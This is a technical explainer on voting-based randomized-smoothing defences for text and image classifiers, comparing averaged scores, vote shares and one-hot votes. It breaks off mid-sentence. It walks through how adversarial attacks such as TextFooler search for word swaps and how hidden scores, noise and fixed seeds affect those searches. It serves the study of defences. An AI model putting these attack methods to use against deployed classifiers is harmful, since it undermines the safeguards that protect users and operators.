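# Averaged scores, majority votes and one-hot votes in classifiers that vote over randomised copies of an input

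## How a classifier defends itself by voting over altered copies

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed list of classes. An attacker can often make a neural network classifier give a wrong answer by changing the input so slightly that a human would still label it the same way. Some defences classify many randomly altered copies of the input, rather than relying on a single classification, and combine the results, most simply by majority vote. These defences exist for both text and images, and they differ in how they alter the copies and how they combine the results.

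### Adversarial inputs

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term adversarial example for a modified input that stays close to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. In text, the change can be a single word. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives examples for a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT. The classifier labels "The tenderness of the piece is still intact" as positive, but replacing "intact" with "untouched" changes the label to negative. A typing error can have the same effect, as when a zero replaces the first "o" of "worthwhile" in "A worthwhile way to spend two hours".

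The standard image example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph and worked out, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the model's error. Then they changed every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that would increase the error. The amount was about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, and the two pictures look the same to a person. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the result, in which the network called the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

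Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change can have a large effect, using a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. If the image has $n$ pixels and the weights have average size $m$, an attacker who shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by $\epsilon m n$. No single pixel changes visibly, but the effect grows with the number of pixels. Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because its ups and downs are unrelated to the weights and its expected effect on the total is zero. A classifier may therefore cope well with random noise and still fail under a much smaller change chosen by an attacker.

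Newer models still have this weakness, though its severity varies a good deal. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports attacks meant to force a particular wrong output from models that handle both images and text. The attacks succeeded about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision and at least 26% of the time on FastVLM.

### Copy, alter, classify, combine

The defence makes $n$ copies of every input, without first checking it for tampering, and alters each copy at random, independently of the others. An ordinary model, called the base classifier, labels each altered copy separately. A final rule combines the $n$ results into one answer.

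The alteration depends on the kind of input. Zeng and colleagues' defence, RanMASK, replaces a random selection of the words in each copy with a blank marker. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) does the same but then has a language model fill the gaps, so that the base classifier receives complete sentences. For images, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) adds Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve whose width, $\sigma$, sets the strength of the noise. Other image defences add noise and then remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones.

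Altering the input at random can help by disrupting the attacker's changes. Zeng and colleagues argue that an attacker who has changed several words usually needs most of them to reach the base classifier together, since part of the change is often too little to flip the label. If the defence hides enough words at random, few copies will contain the whole set. Cohen and colleagues offer a similar intuition for images, where the added noise is much larger than the adversarial changes and drowns them out. These arguments don't guarantee that the defence will work, and some adversarial changes can survive alteration. OpenAI describes adversarial images that were printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone, after which a classifier still labelled a washer as a safe.

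Altering the input also lowers accuracy, because it removes information that the base classifier needs. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues' system labelled 67% of untampered images correctly at $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. With text, the loss depends on the task. Zeng and colleagues could hide 90% of the words in news items and still get the topic right 91.1% of the time. When they did the same to sentences from film reviews, they classified only 49.6% correctly as positive or negative, which is no better than chance. Many words in a news item indicate its topic, but the sentiment of a sentence may depend on a single word. To limit the loss, both groups train the base classifier on altered inputs of the kind it will receive in use. Gietz and Kalita leave the classifier unchanged and train the gap-filling model instead.

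### The smoothed classifier

Behind the procedure stands an idealised object, the smoothed classifier, which researchers write as $g$. Let $f$ be the base classifier and $A(x)$ a randomly altered copy of the input $x$. Then

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c} \; P\big(f(A(x)) = c\big).$$

$g(x)$ is the class that the base classifier returns most often over all the random alterations the defence might make. The same definition applies to masked text and noisy images, and only $A$ changes.

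Zeng and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "I really like the movie". An attacker has changed two words, giving "I truly like this movie". The defence keeps three of the five words in each copy and hides the other two, and the base classifier chooses between positive, negative and neutral. Five random draws give these copies, with dots for the hidden words:

| Copy | Text that reaches the base classifier | Label |
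|---|---|---|
| 1 | I … like … movie | POSITIVE |
| 2 | I truly … this … | NEGATIVE |
| 3 | … truly like … movie | POSITIVE |
| 4 | I … … this movie | NEUTRAL |
| 5 | … truly like this … | POSITIVE |

In this toy example, POSITIVE gets three of the five votes, and NEGATIVE and NEUTRAL get one each, so the combined answer is POSITIVE. The fifth copy is labelled correctly even though it contains both of the attacker's words. Only the three copies labelled POSITIVE contain the word "like". The vote is correct mainly because "like" survived the masking in enough copies, and only partly because the masking removed the attacker's words.

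$g$ is defined over every possible alteration, and the five copies are only a sample of these. A five-word sentence allows only ten ways of keeping three words, so one could check them all, but this soon becomes impractical for longer inputs. A 20-word text with five words hidden has 15,504 masked versions, and the base classifier would have to run on each one. (Zeng and colleagues give 1,860,480 for this case, which counts each set of five words once for every order in which they could be drawn.) Gaussian noise allows infinitely many alterations. Any real system therefore estimates $g$ from a limited number of copies, and the estimate can be wrong.

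How often the vote goes wrong depends on how clear the majority is. If the base classifier would return POSITIVE on 60% of all possible copies, a vote over five copies gives POSITIVE an outright majority about 68% of the time. Eleven copies raise this to 75%, and a hundred to 97%. Cohen and colleagues deal with close votes by letting the system decline to answer when the leading class is not clearly ahead. On ImageNet, at their lower noise level, it declined for 12% of images when voting over 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

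### Scores, accuracy and attackers

A vote uses only the label of each copy, but to choose that label the base classifier first computes a number for every class. These numbers are called logits and can take any value. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the largest logit always has the largest probability, so the conversion never changes the label of a single copy. Papers on voting defences use the word "logit" loosely. Gietz and Kalita use it for scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which are usually called probabilities, so "score" is a safer word for either quantity.

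The final rule can average these scores over the copies, report the fraction of copies that voted for each class, or report only the winning class.

Two percentages measure how well the resulting system performs. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly when a given attack tries to make it mislabel them. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on news topics, an undefended classifier built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, had a clean accuracy of 93.9% but a robust accuracy of only 15.8% against TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms. In a separate run against DeepWordBug, which introduces small spelling changes, the same kind of classifier had a robust accuracy of 33.0%. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model, so a better attack can lower it even if the model has not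 changed.

Attacks differ above all in what the attacker knows. NIST's taxonomy supplies the usual distinctions:

- A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's internal parameters and any defence around it.
- A score-based attacker can only send in inputs, but gets back the model's score for every class.
- A label-only attacker, whom NIST calls decision-based, can also send in inputs but gets back nothing except the predicted class.

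The pixel-by-pixel method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs white-box access, because the attacker must compute how the error depends on each pixel. TextFooler and DeepWordBug are score-based. They make a change, measure its effect on the scores, and repeat until the label flips.

### Certified-style defences

Voting over altered copies is popular partly because it can provide a certificate, which is a proof, usually holding with a stated probability, that no change to the input up to a given size alters the prediction. Cohen and colleagues contrast defences that have such proofs with empirical defences, which have only been shown to withstand particular attacks.

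The difference between a construction that could support a proof and the proof itself is largely the amount of computation required. Cohen and colleagues needed 100 copies and 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet photograph, but used 100,000 copies and 110 seconds to certify one. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, still describe computation on that scale as an obstacle to real-time use, and propose training a second model to predict the outcome of the vote in a single step. The text defences also separate the two tasks, but with fewer copies. Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 copies of each text to compute certificates but 100 to measure robust accuracy under attack. Gietz and Kalita used 11 copies under attack and computed their certificates in separate trials.

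A defence that runs this way can reasonably be called "certified-style". It has the architecture of a certified defence, but it answers queries using few copies and often computes no proof for the given input. Even where a proof exists, it applies to the smoothed classifier $g$, and a vote over a handful of fresh copies can still disagree with $g$. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays inside the certified range can sometimes push the vote so close to a tie that their system declines to answer most of the time. The robust accuracies that papers report for certified-style defences are therefore empirical and depend on the attack used.

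### Two reasons for an attack to fail

An attack on a voting defence may fail because no input available to the attacker would fool the combined classifier, or because such inputs exist but the search missed them, for instance because the system's output gave the attacker too little information. Robust accuracy counts both cases as successes for the defence. This is a practical worry because, according to NIST, the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and later broken by stronger attacks.

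Changing the rule for combining the copies leaves the random alterations, the base classifier and each copy's label unchanged. It affects only the last step, and therefore what a score-based attacker can read. Yet in most of Zeng and colleagues' comparisons, the same defence had a higher robust accuracy when it reported votes than when it averaged scores, sometimes by tens of percentage points. The combining rule may leave fewer inputs that fool the classifier, or it may only make those inputs harder to find, and these two cases are easiest to confuse when nothing else about the defence changes.

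## The three voting rules and when they choose different labels

Once the base classifier has scored all $n$ copies, only the combining rule remains. Let $p_i(c)$ be the probability that the classifier gives class $c$ on copy $i$. The class with the highest probability on that copy is its vote, $y_i$. The three rules then compute, for every class $c$:

$$\text{averaged scores:}\quad \bar p(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(c)$$

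$$\text{vote share:}\quad v(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[y_i=c]$$

$$\text{one-hot vote:}\quad h(c)=1\ \text{if}\ c\ \text{has the largest vote share, and}\ 0\ \text{otherwise}$$

The bracket $\mathbf{1}[y_i=c]$ equals 1 if copy $i$ votes for $c$ and 0 otherwise. Under every rule, the predicted label is the class with the largest output.

Gietz and Kalita illustrate the rules with two classes and five copies:

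| Copy | Class 1 | Class 2 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | class 1 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.24 | class 1 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | class 1 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.19 | class 1 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.84 | class 2 |

Averaging gives (0.726, 0.274). Class 1 has four votes out of five, so the vote share is (0.8, 0.2) and the one-hot vote is (1, 0). All three rules choose class 1 here.

The vote share is also an average, but of rounded scores. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the rounding as a "hardmax", which replaces a copy's highest score with 1 and the others with 0. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) calls the average of the unrounded scores a soft expectation and the average of the rounded scores a hard expectation. One-hot voting rounds again after averaging.

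The second rounding gives a 1 to the class with the largest vote share, so it cannot change the label. Except in ties, vote share and one-hot voting choose the same label on the same copies, and an input that fools one also fools the other. Averaging can choose a different label from the other two because it skips the first rounding.

### When averaging and voting disagree

Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.55 on three copies of the input and 0.02 on the other two. The vote picks the right class by three to two, but averaging picks the wrong class because the right class's average probability is 0.338. If the probabilities are instead 0.49 on three copies and 0.95 on the other two, the vote picks the wrong class by three to two, but averaging picks the right class because its average probability is 0.674.

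With two classes, a majority vote depends only on whether each copy's probability for the right class is above or below one half, while an average also depends on how far that probability is from one half. The two rules differ in the same way as a median and a mean. With an odd number of copies, the median probability of the right class is above one half exactly when most copies vote for that class, so the median and the majority vote always give the same label.

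Averaging and majority voting can disagree even when the vote isn't close. If the right class gets a probability of 0.51 on four copies and 0.01 on a fifth, it wins the vote four to one, but its average probability is 0.41. Only a unanimous vote guarantees that averaging will agree. In practice the rules agree far more often than this suggests, because when the base classifier's probabilities are close to 0 or 1 on every copy, their average is almost the same as the vote share.

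With three or more classes, averaging can choose a class that received no votes. Suppose the classifier scores classes A, B and C at (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) on three copies and (0.05, 0.45, 0.50) on the other two. A wins the vote by three to two. The averages are 0.32, 0.45 and 0.23, so averaging chooses B, which was a close second on every copy. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) tried a vote-counting rule that can also choose B in such cases. Their defence, *ATHENA*, classifies differently transformed versions of an image, and each version gives one vote to each of its two most probable classes. They reasoned that an unsure classifier may have ranked the right answer second. In the example, B would get five votes, A three and C two.

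Which rule is more accurate depends on the kind of errors the classifier makes on the copies. *On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) reports almost no difference between the rules for combining four different recognisers of handwritten digits. Averaging the probabilities got 98.05% right and majority voting 97.96%. *Sum versus vote fusion in multiple classifier systems* (Kittler and Alkoot, 2003) analyses a simplified case with two classes and equally good classifiers whose errors are independent. In this case, averaging always does better if the errors follow a bell curve, but voting can do better if very large errors are more common than in a bell curve.

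The result that favours voting when errors are large assumes that the errors are independent. An attacker tries to cause large errors, but a voting defence makes all its copies from the same tampered input. If the tampering misleads the base classifier on one copy, it may well mislead it on many others, and neither rule is then safe.

### Averaging logits and averaging probabilities

The averages so far have been of probabilities, but many systems average the raw logits instead, which can lead to a different label. With two classes, the label depends on each copy's margin, which is the logit of the right class minus the logit of the wrong one. Suppose five copies have margins of +1, +1, +1, +1 and −6. The mean margin is −0.4, so averaging logits picks the wrong class. Softmax converts a margin of +1 into a probability of 0.731 and a margin of −6 into one of about 0.002. The mean probability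 is therefore about 0.585, so averaging probabilities picks the right class, as does the majority vote, by four to one.

*Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) derives what logit averaging amounts to. If $z_i(c)$ is the logit of class $c$ on copy $i$, then

$$\log p_i(c)=z_i(c)-\log\sum_k e^{z_i(k)}.$$

The subtracted term is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which class scores highest. Averaging the logits therefore picks the same class as averaging the log probabilities or multiplying the probabilities. In the example, the five probabilities of the right class multiply to about 0.0007 and those of the wrong class to about 0.0052.

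Multiplication lets any one copy nearly veto a class, since one tiny factor can outweigh several large ones. Kittler and colleagues warned of this in what they call the product rule, which got only 84.69% of their digits right, fewer than the worst of their four recognisers did alone. Their case was extreme because some recognisers could give the right class a probability of exactly zero, which no other score can offset. Finite logits never produce an exact zero, but a negative enough margin has much the same effect.

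Engineers still have good reasons to average logits. *HEDGE* (2026), a detector of AI-generated images, averages the logits of five models because softmax turns large differences between logits into probabilities that are all close to 0 or 1, which can hide how strongly the models disagree. Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, call logit averaging crucial to the accuracy of their combined models. Neither paper concerns an attacker who is trying to produce extreme logits. Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *E-SMAD*, do consider attackers, and they also average the logits of three models trained to differ from one another. They argue that this makes the decision smoother and less sensitive to adversarial changes. It may when the models' logits are of similar size, but averaging does not stop one extreme value from deciding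 the result.

Papers use "logit" loosely, so a method's name does not reliably show whether it averages probabilities or logits. For example, *PEFT for Speech* (2024) lists a rule called "Average Output Logits" that averages probabilities. Meng and colleagues treat the two averages as separate rules, AVEP for probabilities and AVEL for logits.

### Calibration

Averaging probabilities also depends on how confident the base classifier is in general, which the other rules ignore. Multiplying all its logits by the same positive number makes it more or less confident without changing any copy's vote or the sign of the mean margin. It does change the mean probability, as the five margins from the last example show:

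| Logits multiplied by | Mean margin | Mean probability of the right class | Vote share of the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.04 | 0.491 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.585 | 0.8 |
| 10 | −4 | 0.800 | 0.8 |

When the logits are small, softmax is nearly linear, so averaging probabilities gives the same answer as averaging logits. When they are large, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, and the average approaches each label's share of the votes. Averaging probabilities therefore falls between averaging logits and counting votes, and is closer to counting votes when the base classifier is more confident.

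A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The software library scikit-learn calls averaging "soft voting" and counting labels "hard voting", and it recommends soft voting for well-calibrated classifiers. The documentation of mlxtend's *EnsembleVoteClassifier* recommends soft voting only if the classifiers are well calibrated.

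Calibration on ordinary inputs helps little against attacks, which often produce wrong answers with high confidence. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, give this as a reason to prefer votes. They had seen one weak model pull the summed logits of three models towards the wrong class.

### One corrupted copy, or many

Suppose an attacker fully controls the base classifier's output on only one of the $n$ copies. A class's average probability or vote share is the mean of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, one per copy, so the attacker can change it by at most $1/n$. The gap between two classes can change by at most $2/n$, because one class may lose what the other gains. With 11 copies, a vote of seven to four survives any single corrupted copy, but a vote of six to five may not.

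Raw logits have no such limit, so one sufficiently large logit can outweigh those of any number of correctly classified copies. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) raises this objection to averaging the logits of noisy recordings, because attackers can design adversarial examples to have very large logits.

Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, observed the problem in image classifiers. Standard networks compute scores for many regions of a picture and average them. The researchers covered 3% of each picture with an adversarial patch, an area whose pixels the attacker can set freely. The patch tended to produce extremely large logits for the wrong class, which dominated the average. Converting each region's logits to probabilities or to a one-hot label keeps the region's contribution to each class between 0 and 1.

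That limit is useful only if the attacker's change reaches few of the outputs being combined. In the standard network that Xiang and colleagues tested, each region's score depended on an area of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the whole picture, so a small patch could influence most of the scores. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the patch raised the share of regions with a wrong label from 15.3% to 56.4%. Limiting each region to $1/n$ of the total offers little protection when more than half of them are wrong. Their defence starts with a network in which each score depends on a much smaller area, so the patch can corrupt only a few scores.

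The same reasoning applies to randomly altered copies. Gietz and Kalita mask 30% of the words, so a word that an attacker changes survives in about 70% of the copies. If the attacker changes two words in a long text, at least one survives in about 91% of the copies. Zeng and colleagues mask 90% of the words in some of their tests, so one changed word would survive in only a tenth of the copies. Gaussian noise removes nothing, so every noisy copy of an image contains the attacker's whole change, though the noise partly hides it. A copy that contains the change may still get the right label, but the $1/n$ limit no longer protects the result.

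Voting limits the effect of a large change to one copy, but it can be more fragile than averaging when small changes reach many copies. Suppose the right class has probabilities of 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.95 and 0.95 across five copies. It wins the vote unanimously, and its average is 0.686. If an attacker lowers each of the first three probabilities by 0.02, the right class loses the vote three to two, while its average falls only to 0.674.

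### Ties and small numbers of copies

Averaged scores rarely tie, but votes often do when there are few copies. If there are two classes and the base classifier would label 60% of all possible copies correctly, a vote over ten copies ties about 20% of the time, and a vote over a hundred ties about 1% of the time. An odd number of copies prevents ties when there are two classes, but not when there are more. For example, Gietz and Kalita classify news items into four topics using 11 copies, which can still split five, five and one.

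When two classes tie for the most votes, their vote shares are equal. A one-hot vote can mark only one class, and Devvrit and colleagues pick one of the tied classes arbitrarily. Two programs that break ties differently can therefore return different labels from identical votes.

With several classes, the winner also need not have a majority. If there are four classes, one can win with four votes out of eleven. The strict term for this is plurality voting, but the mlxtend documentation notes that it uses "majority voting" for this case as well. Papers on voting defences often use the term this way too.

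With few copies, the result also depends heavily on chance. Vote share and one-hot voting are certain to agree only if they use the same copies, and a defence normally makes new ones for each query. If 60% of all possible copies of an input would get the right label, two separate votes over 11 copies disagree about 37% of the time, even under the same rule. In one test on 1,000 unaltered news items, Gietz and Kalita measured an accuracy of 95.9% with vote share and 95.7% with one-hot voting. This two-item difference must come from ties or different random copies, probably the latter, because the two rules otherwise choose the same labels.

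### Taking the largest score

Gietz and Kalita call the one-hot vote "naive max", which is easily confused with an older rule that involves no voting. The older rule, which Kittler and colleagues call the max rule, gives each class the highest score it received on any copy:

$$m(c)=\max_i\, p_i(c).$$

Under the max rule, one very confident copy can decide the result. If the right class has a probability of 0.9 on four copies and 0.05 on the fifth, and the wrong class has 0.95 on the fifth, the right class wins the majority vote four to one and has an average of 0.73. The max rule still chooses the wrong class, because 0.95 is the highest single score. On the handwritten digits, the max rule got 93.93% right, about four percentage points below majority voting.

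*Smooth-Reduce*, by Joshi, Pham and colleagues, uses both this rule and voting, at different stages. The method slightly enlarges an image and cuts out overlapping patches, typically 25 for the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. It adds random noise to the patches, classifies each one, and takes either the maximum or the mean score for each class across the patches. The class with the highest resulting score receives one vote. The method then repeats the process with new noise and counts the votes.

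Like Cohen and colleagues' system, Smooth-Reduce returns no label when the result is unclear. On ImageNet photographs at the highest noise level, this happened for 10.8% of images when taking the maximum and 4.8% when taking the mean. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the maximum can repeatedly select the same misleading patch, whereas the mean balances that patch against the others.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, also average first and vote afterwards, but they average the logits of several models on the same noisy copy. Training the same kind of network $k$ times from different random starting points gives models that react somewhat differently to the noise. Averaging them leaves the expected margin unchanged but multiplies the part of its variance that comes from the noise by

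$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k},$$

where $\zeta$ measures how strongly the models' reactions are correlated. If they are unrelated, $\zeta$ is 0 and ten models cut this variance to a tenth. If they are identical, $\zeta$ is 1 and averaging achieves nothing. A steadier margin falls on the same side of zero for more of the noisy copies, so the vote becomes more one-sided. This helps when the expected margin favours the right class. When an attacker has already pushed it towards the wrong one, the same averaging makes the wrong majority larger.

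## What each rule shows an attacker

The success of a score-based attack against a voting defence depends on how much the combining rule reveals. TextFooler, a common test of text defences, uses the classifier's scores at every stage of its search.

### How a greedy attack searches a text

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) points out that if a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ possible substitutes, an attacker can write $(T+1)^W-1$ altered versions. For a news item of 43 words with 50 synonyms each, that is about $10^{73}$. Nobody can try them all, so most attacks are greedy, changing one word at a time and keeping whichever change looks best at that moment.

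TextFooler begins by ranking the words. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, define the importance of a word $w$ in a text $X$ as the fall in the right class's score when they delete it:

$$I_w = F_Y(X)-F_Y(X\setminus w)$$

Here $F_Y$ is the score of the right class $Y$. If deleting "excellent" lowers that score from 0.90 to 0.70, its importance is 0.20. If the deletion also changes the label, the formula adds the amount by which the new class's score rose. TextFooler sorts the words by importance, drops function words such as "the" and "when", and starts with the word at the top:

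1. It collects up to 50 near-synonyms and discards any that are a different part of speech or change the meaning of the sentence too much.
2. It submits the text once with each remaining synonym.
3. If any synonym changes the label, the attack has succeeded. It picks the successful version closest in meaning to the original and stops.
4. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that gives the right class the lowest score, but only if that score is lower than the current one. If no synonym lowers the score, it leaves the word alone.
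5. It moves on to the next word in the ranking, and fails if it runs out of words.

This reduced the accuracy of an undefended BERT news-topic classifier from 94.2% to 12.5%, using an average of 357 queries per text. The scores make such a short search possible.

### One attack under three rules

Suppose an attacker replaces four words, one after another, in an input to a defence with two classes and 11 copies. The numbers below are invented, and every row uses the same 11 random alterations.

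| Words replaced | Averaged score of the right class | Vote share | One-hot vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 11/11 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 10/11 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 8/11 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 6/11 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 5/11 | 0 |

The text with four replacements fools the classifier under all three rules. With averaged scores, the score falls after every replacement, so TextFooler keeps each one and reaches that text. TextFooler also reaches it with vote shares, but these change in steps of one eleventh.

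With one-hot votes, TextFooler never submits the text with all four replacements. It tries the first replacement, but the score stays at 1, so it restores the original word. It then tries the second replacement on the original text, and the score again stays at 1, so it restores that word too. Under this rule, TextFooler can succeed only if a single replacement overturns the majority.

This is score hiding. The attack fails because the output lacks the signal that guides its search, although inputs that fool the classifier still exist. Several groups that build voting defences describe this effect. Zeng and colleagues write that greedy attacks get trapped in local minima, which here means texts that no single change appears to improve, even if several changes together would. Gietz and Kalita say that such defences "trick" greedy searches. In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for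 Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) designed their defence to vote but replaced the final vote with averaging for their main tests, because hidden scores could give a false impression of robustness.

When vote share and one-hot voting use the same copies, the same texts fool both, so comparing them isolates the effect of hiding scores. Comparing either with averaged scores isolates it less well, because averaging can choose a different label.

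The vote share can also fail to show an attacker's progress. With 11 copies and two classes, it has only 12 possible values and changes only when a copy changes its label. If a synonym lowers the right class's probability from 0.95 to 0.60 on every copy, the averaged score falls by 0.35 but the vote share stays at 11/11. TextFooler then restores the original word because the vote share hasn't fallen, even though another small drop in probability could have flipped all the copies together.

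### When every deletion returns the same score

The ranking stage has the same problem. Under one-hot voting, deleting a word usually leaves the right class with a score of 1, so most words tie with an importance of $1-1=0$. A word whose deletion changes the label has an importance of 2, because the right class loses 1 and another class gains 1.

TextAttack, a software library that many researchers use to run these attacks, deletes each word or replaces it with an "unknown word" marker, then sorts the words by the resulting scores. If the scores are all equal, the sorting routine still returns an order, but it doesn't show which words matter, so the attacker has wasted one query per word.

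Losing the ranking alone often lowers an attack's success rate only slightly. Yoo and colleagues attacked undefended BERT classifiers on three datasets with three sources of synonyms, once with the words ranked by deletion and once in random order. In seven of the nine comparisons, the success rates differed by at most four percentage points. The largest loss was on Yelp reviews with synonyms from HowNet, a database of word meanings, where success fell from 91.9% to 72.3%. Random order also used fewer queries there, averaging 279 per text instead of 364.

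The random-order attack could still use the scores to choose between synonyms. One-hot voting removes that guidance too, and with it the only basis for keeping a change that doesn't flip the label by itself. This second loss is probably more serious.

### Why light alterations hide more

How much a vote share reveals depends on how much the copies differ. If a defence masks 5% of a 43-word text, each copy lacks only about two words. The copies are nearly identical, so the base classifier tends to give them all the same label, and a replaced word affects almost all of them in the same way. The probability of that label may fall a long way across the copies without any vote changing.

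As a simple model of the difference, suppose the copies' logit margins are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The expected vote share is then $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table compares similar copies (small $s$) with varied ones (large $s$) as an attacker lowers the mean margin.

| Mean margin $m$ | Vote share, similar copies ($s=0.5$) | Vote share, varied copies ($s=2$) |
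|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100.0% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 99.9% | 77.3% |
| 1.0 | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 59.9% |
| 0.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| −0.5 | 15.9% | 40.1% |

An attacker who has lowered the mean margin from 2 to 1 is halfway to a tie. With similar copies, the right class loses on average about a quarter of a vote out of 11, so the attacker will usually see no change in the vote count. With varied copies, it loses more than one and a half votes.

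Zeng and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the predictions spread over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class gets everything and grows as the split becomes more even. Across 1,000 news items at the start of TextFooler's attack, the average entropy was 0.025 when RanMASK masked 5% of the words, 0.102 at 50% and 0.587 at 90%. It was 0.006 for SAFER, a defence that swaps words for random synonyms. With natural logarithms, a vote of 99 to 1 has an entropy of about 0.056 and a vote of 73 to 27 about 0.58.

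With SAFER or 5% masking, a vote share is typically so close to one-hot that it gives an attacker little more information than the label. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Searching for an Effective Defender* that defences with such small alterations force attackers to switch to label-only methods, which are harder to carry out.

Heavy masking gives the attacker small changes in the vote counts to guide the search. At 90% masking, a single replacement appears in only about 10 copies in 100, which limits how many votes it can change. Light masking should protect the classifier least because it removes few of the attacker's words, yet it also gives a greedy search the least information. A weak setting can therefore look strong when robust accuracy is measured under voting.

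### Noise from fresh copies

The table of the four-word attack held the random alterations fixed. A real defence normally draws new ones for every query, so the reported vote share varies even if the text does not. If the base classifier would label a fraction $q$ of all possible copies correctly, the share reported from $n$ copies has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

For $q=0.9$ and 11 copies this is about 0.09, or one whole vote. With 100 copies it is 0.03.

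A one-vote change in the reported share can mislead a greedy search. Suppose a synonym lowers the true share from 0.90 to 0.85, and the attacker measures each text once with 11 fresh copies. The reported share falls only about 51% of the time, stays the same 25% of the time and rises 24% of the time. A synonym with no effect appears to lower the share 35% of the time.

Picking the lowest of many readings makes matters worse. Suppose the current text received 10 votes out of 11 and the attacker tries ten synonyms that have no effect. At least one of them will get nine votes or fewer about 97% of the time, so the attack will almost always keep a useless change. The lowest reading will be eight votes or fewer about 61% of the time. If the attack stores eight votes as the score to beat, a later synonym that really lowers the share to 0.85 will get fewer than eight votes only about 7% of the time.

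Averaged scores also vary, but usually less. If the right class's probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 across copies, its average over 11 copies has a standard deviation of 0.03. This advantage disappears when the base classifier's probabilities are all near 0 or 1.

Moon and colleagues found signs that noise of this kind can account for much of a defence's apparent strength. They trained a classifier on texts with one randomly masked word and estimated its prediction from varying numbers of masked copies. Attacks succeeded 86.65% of the time with one copy, 97.95% with five and 100% with fifty. More copies should make the prediction steadier and no easier to fool, so they concluded that the robustness came largely from the noise obstructing the attack.

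Noise can also help the attacker. If a text's true share is 0.8, an 11-copy vote gives the wrong label about 1.2% of the time. An attacker who submits 300 harmless rewordings with that share has a 97% chance of seeing at least one wrong label, and an attack that stops at the first wrong label will count it as a success. Moon and colleagues took texts that had fooled their own defence and classified them again in 1,000 independent runs. In each run, most of the texts got the right label.

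An attacker who can make enough queries can average out the noise. Separating a true vote share of 0.90 from one of 0.85 by two standard deviations takes about 350 copies of each text, or 32 repeats of an 11-copy query. So fresh randomness mainly increases the number of queries an attacker needs to get the signal from the vote share.

### Fixed random seeds

A defence can instead start its random number generator from the same number, called a seed, at every query, so the same text always gets the same answer. If the attacker replaces one word with another, the defence masks the same positions as before, and every copy that hides the replaced word is unchanged. Any difference in the vote share must then come from the replacement rather than from noise. The share still moves in steps, and a one-hot vote still gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.

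Deleting a word shortens the text, so the generator may produce different positions to mask, which brings some noise back into the importance ranking. Replacing the word with an "unknown word" marker avoids this problem by keeping the length the same.

A fixed seed makes the search easier, but the attacker may find a text that fools only those particular 11 copies, while the smoothed classifier $g$ would still label it correctly. The attack might then fail on new copies. A defence could also compute the seed from the text itself. The attacker would then learn nothing new by resubmitting the same text, and every rewording would bring fresh noise.

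### The missing gradient

White-box attacks on images run into a similar obstacle. They use the gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to the pixels alters a score fastest. The gradient of an averaged score is the average of the copies' gradients:

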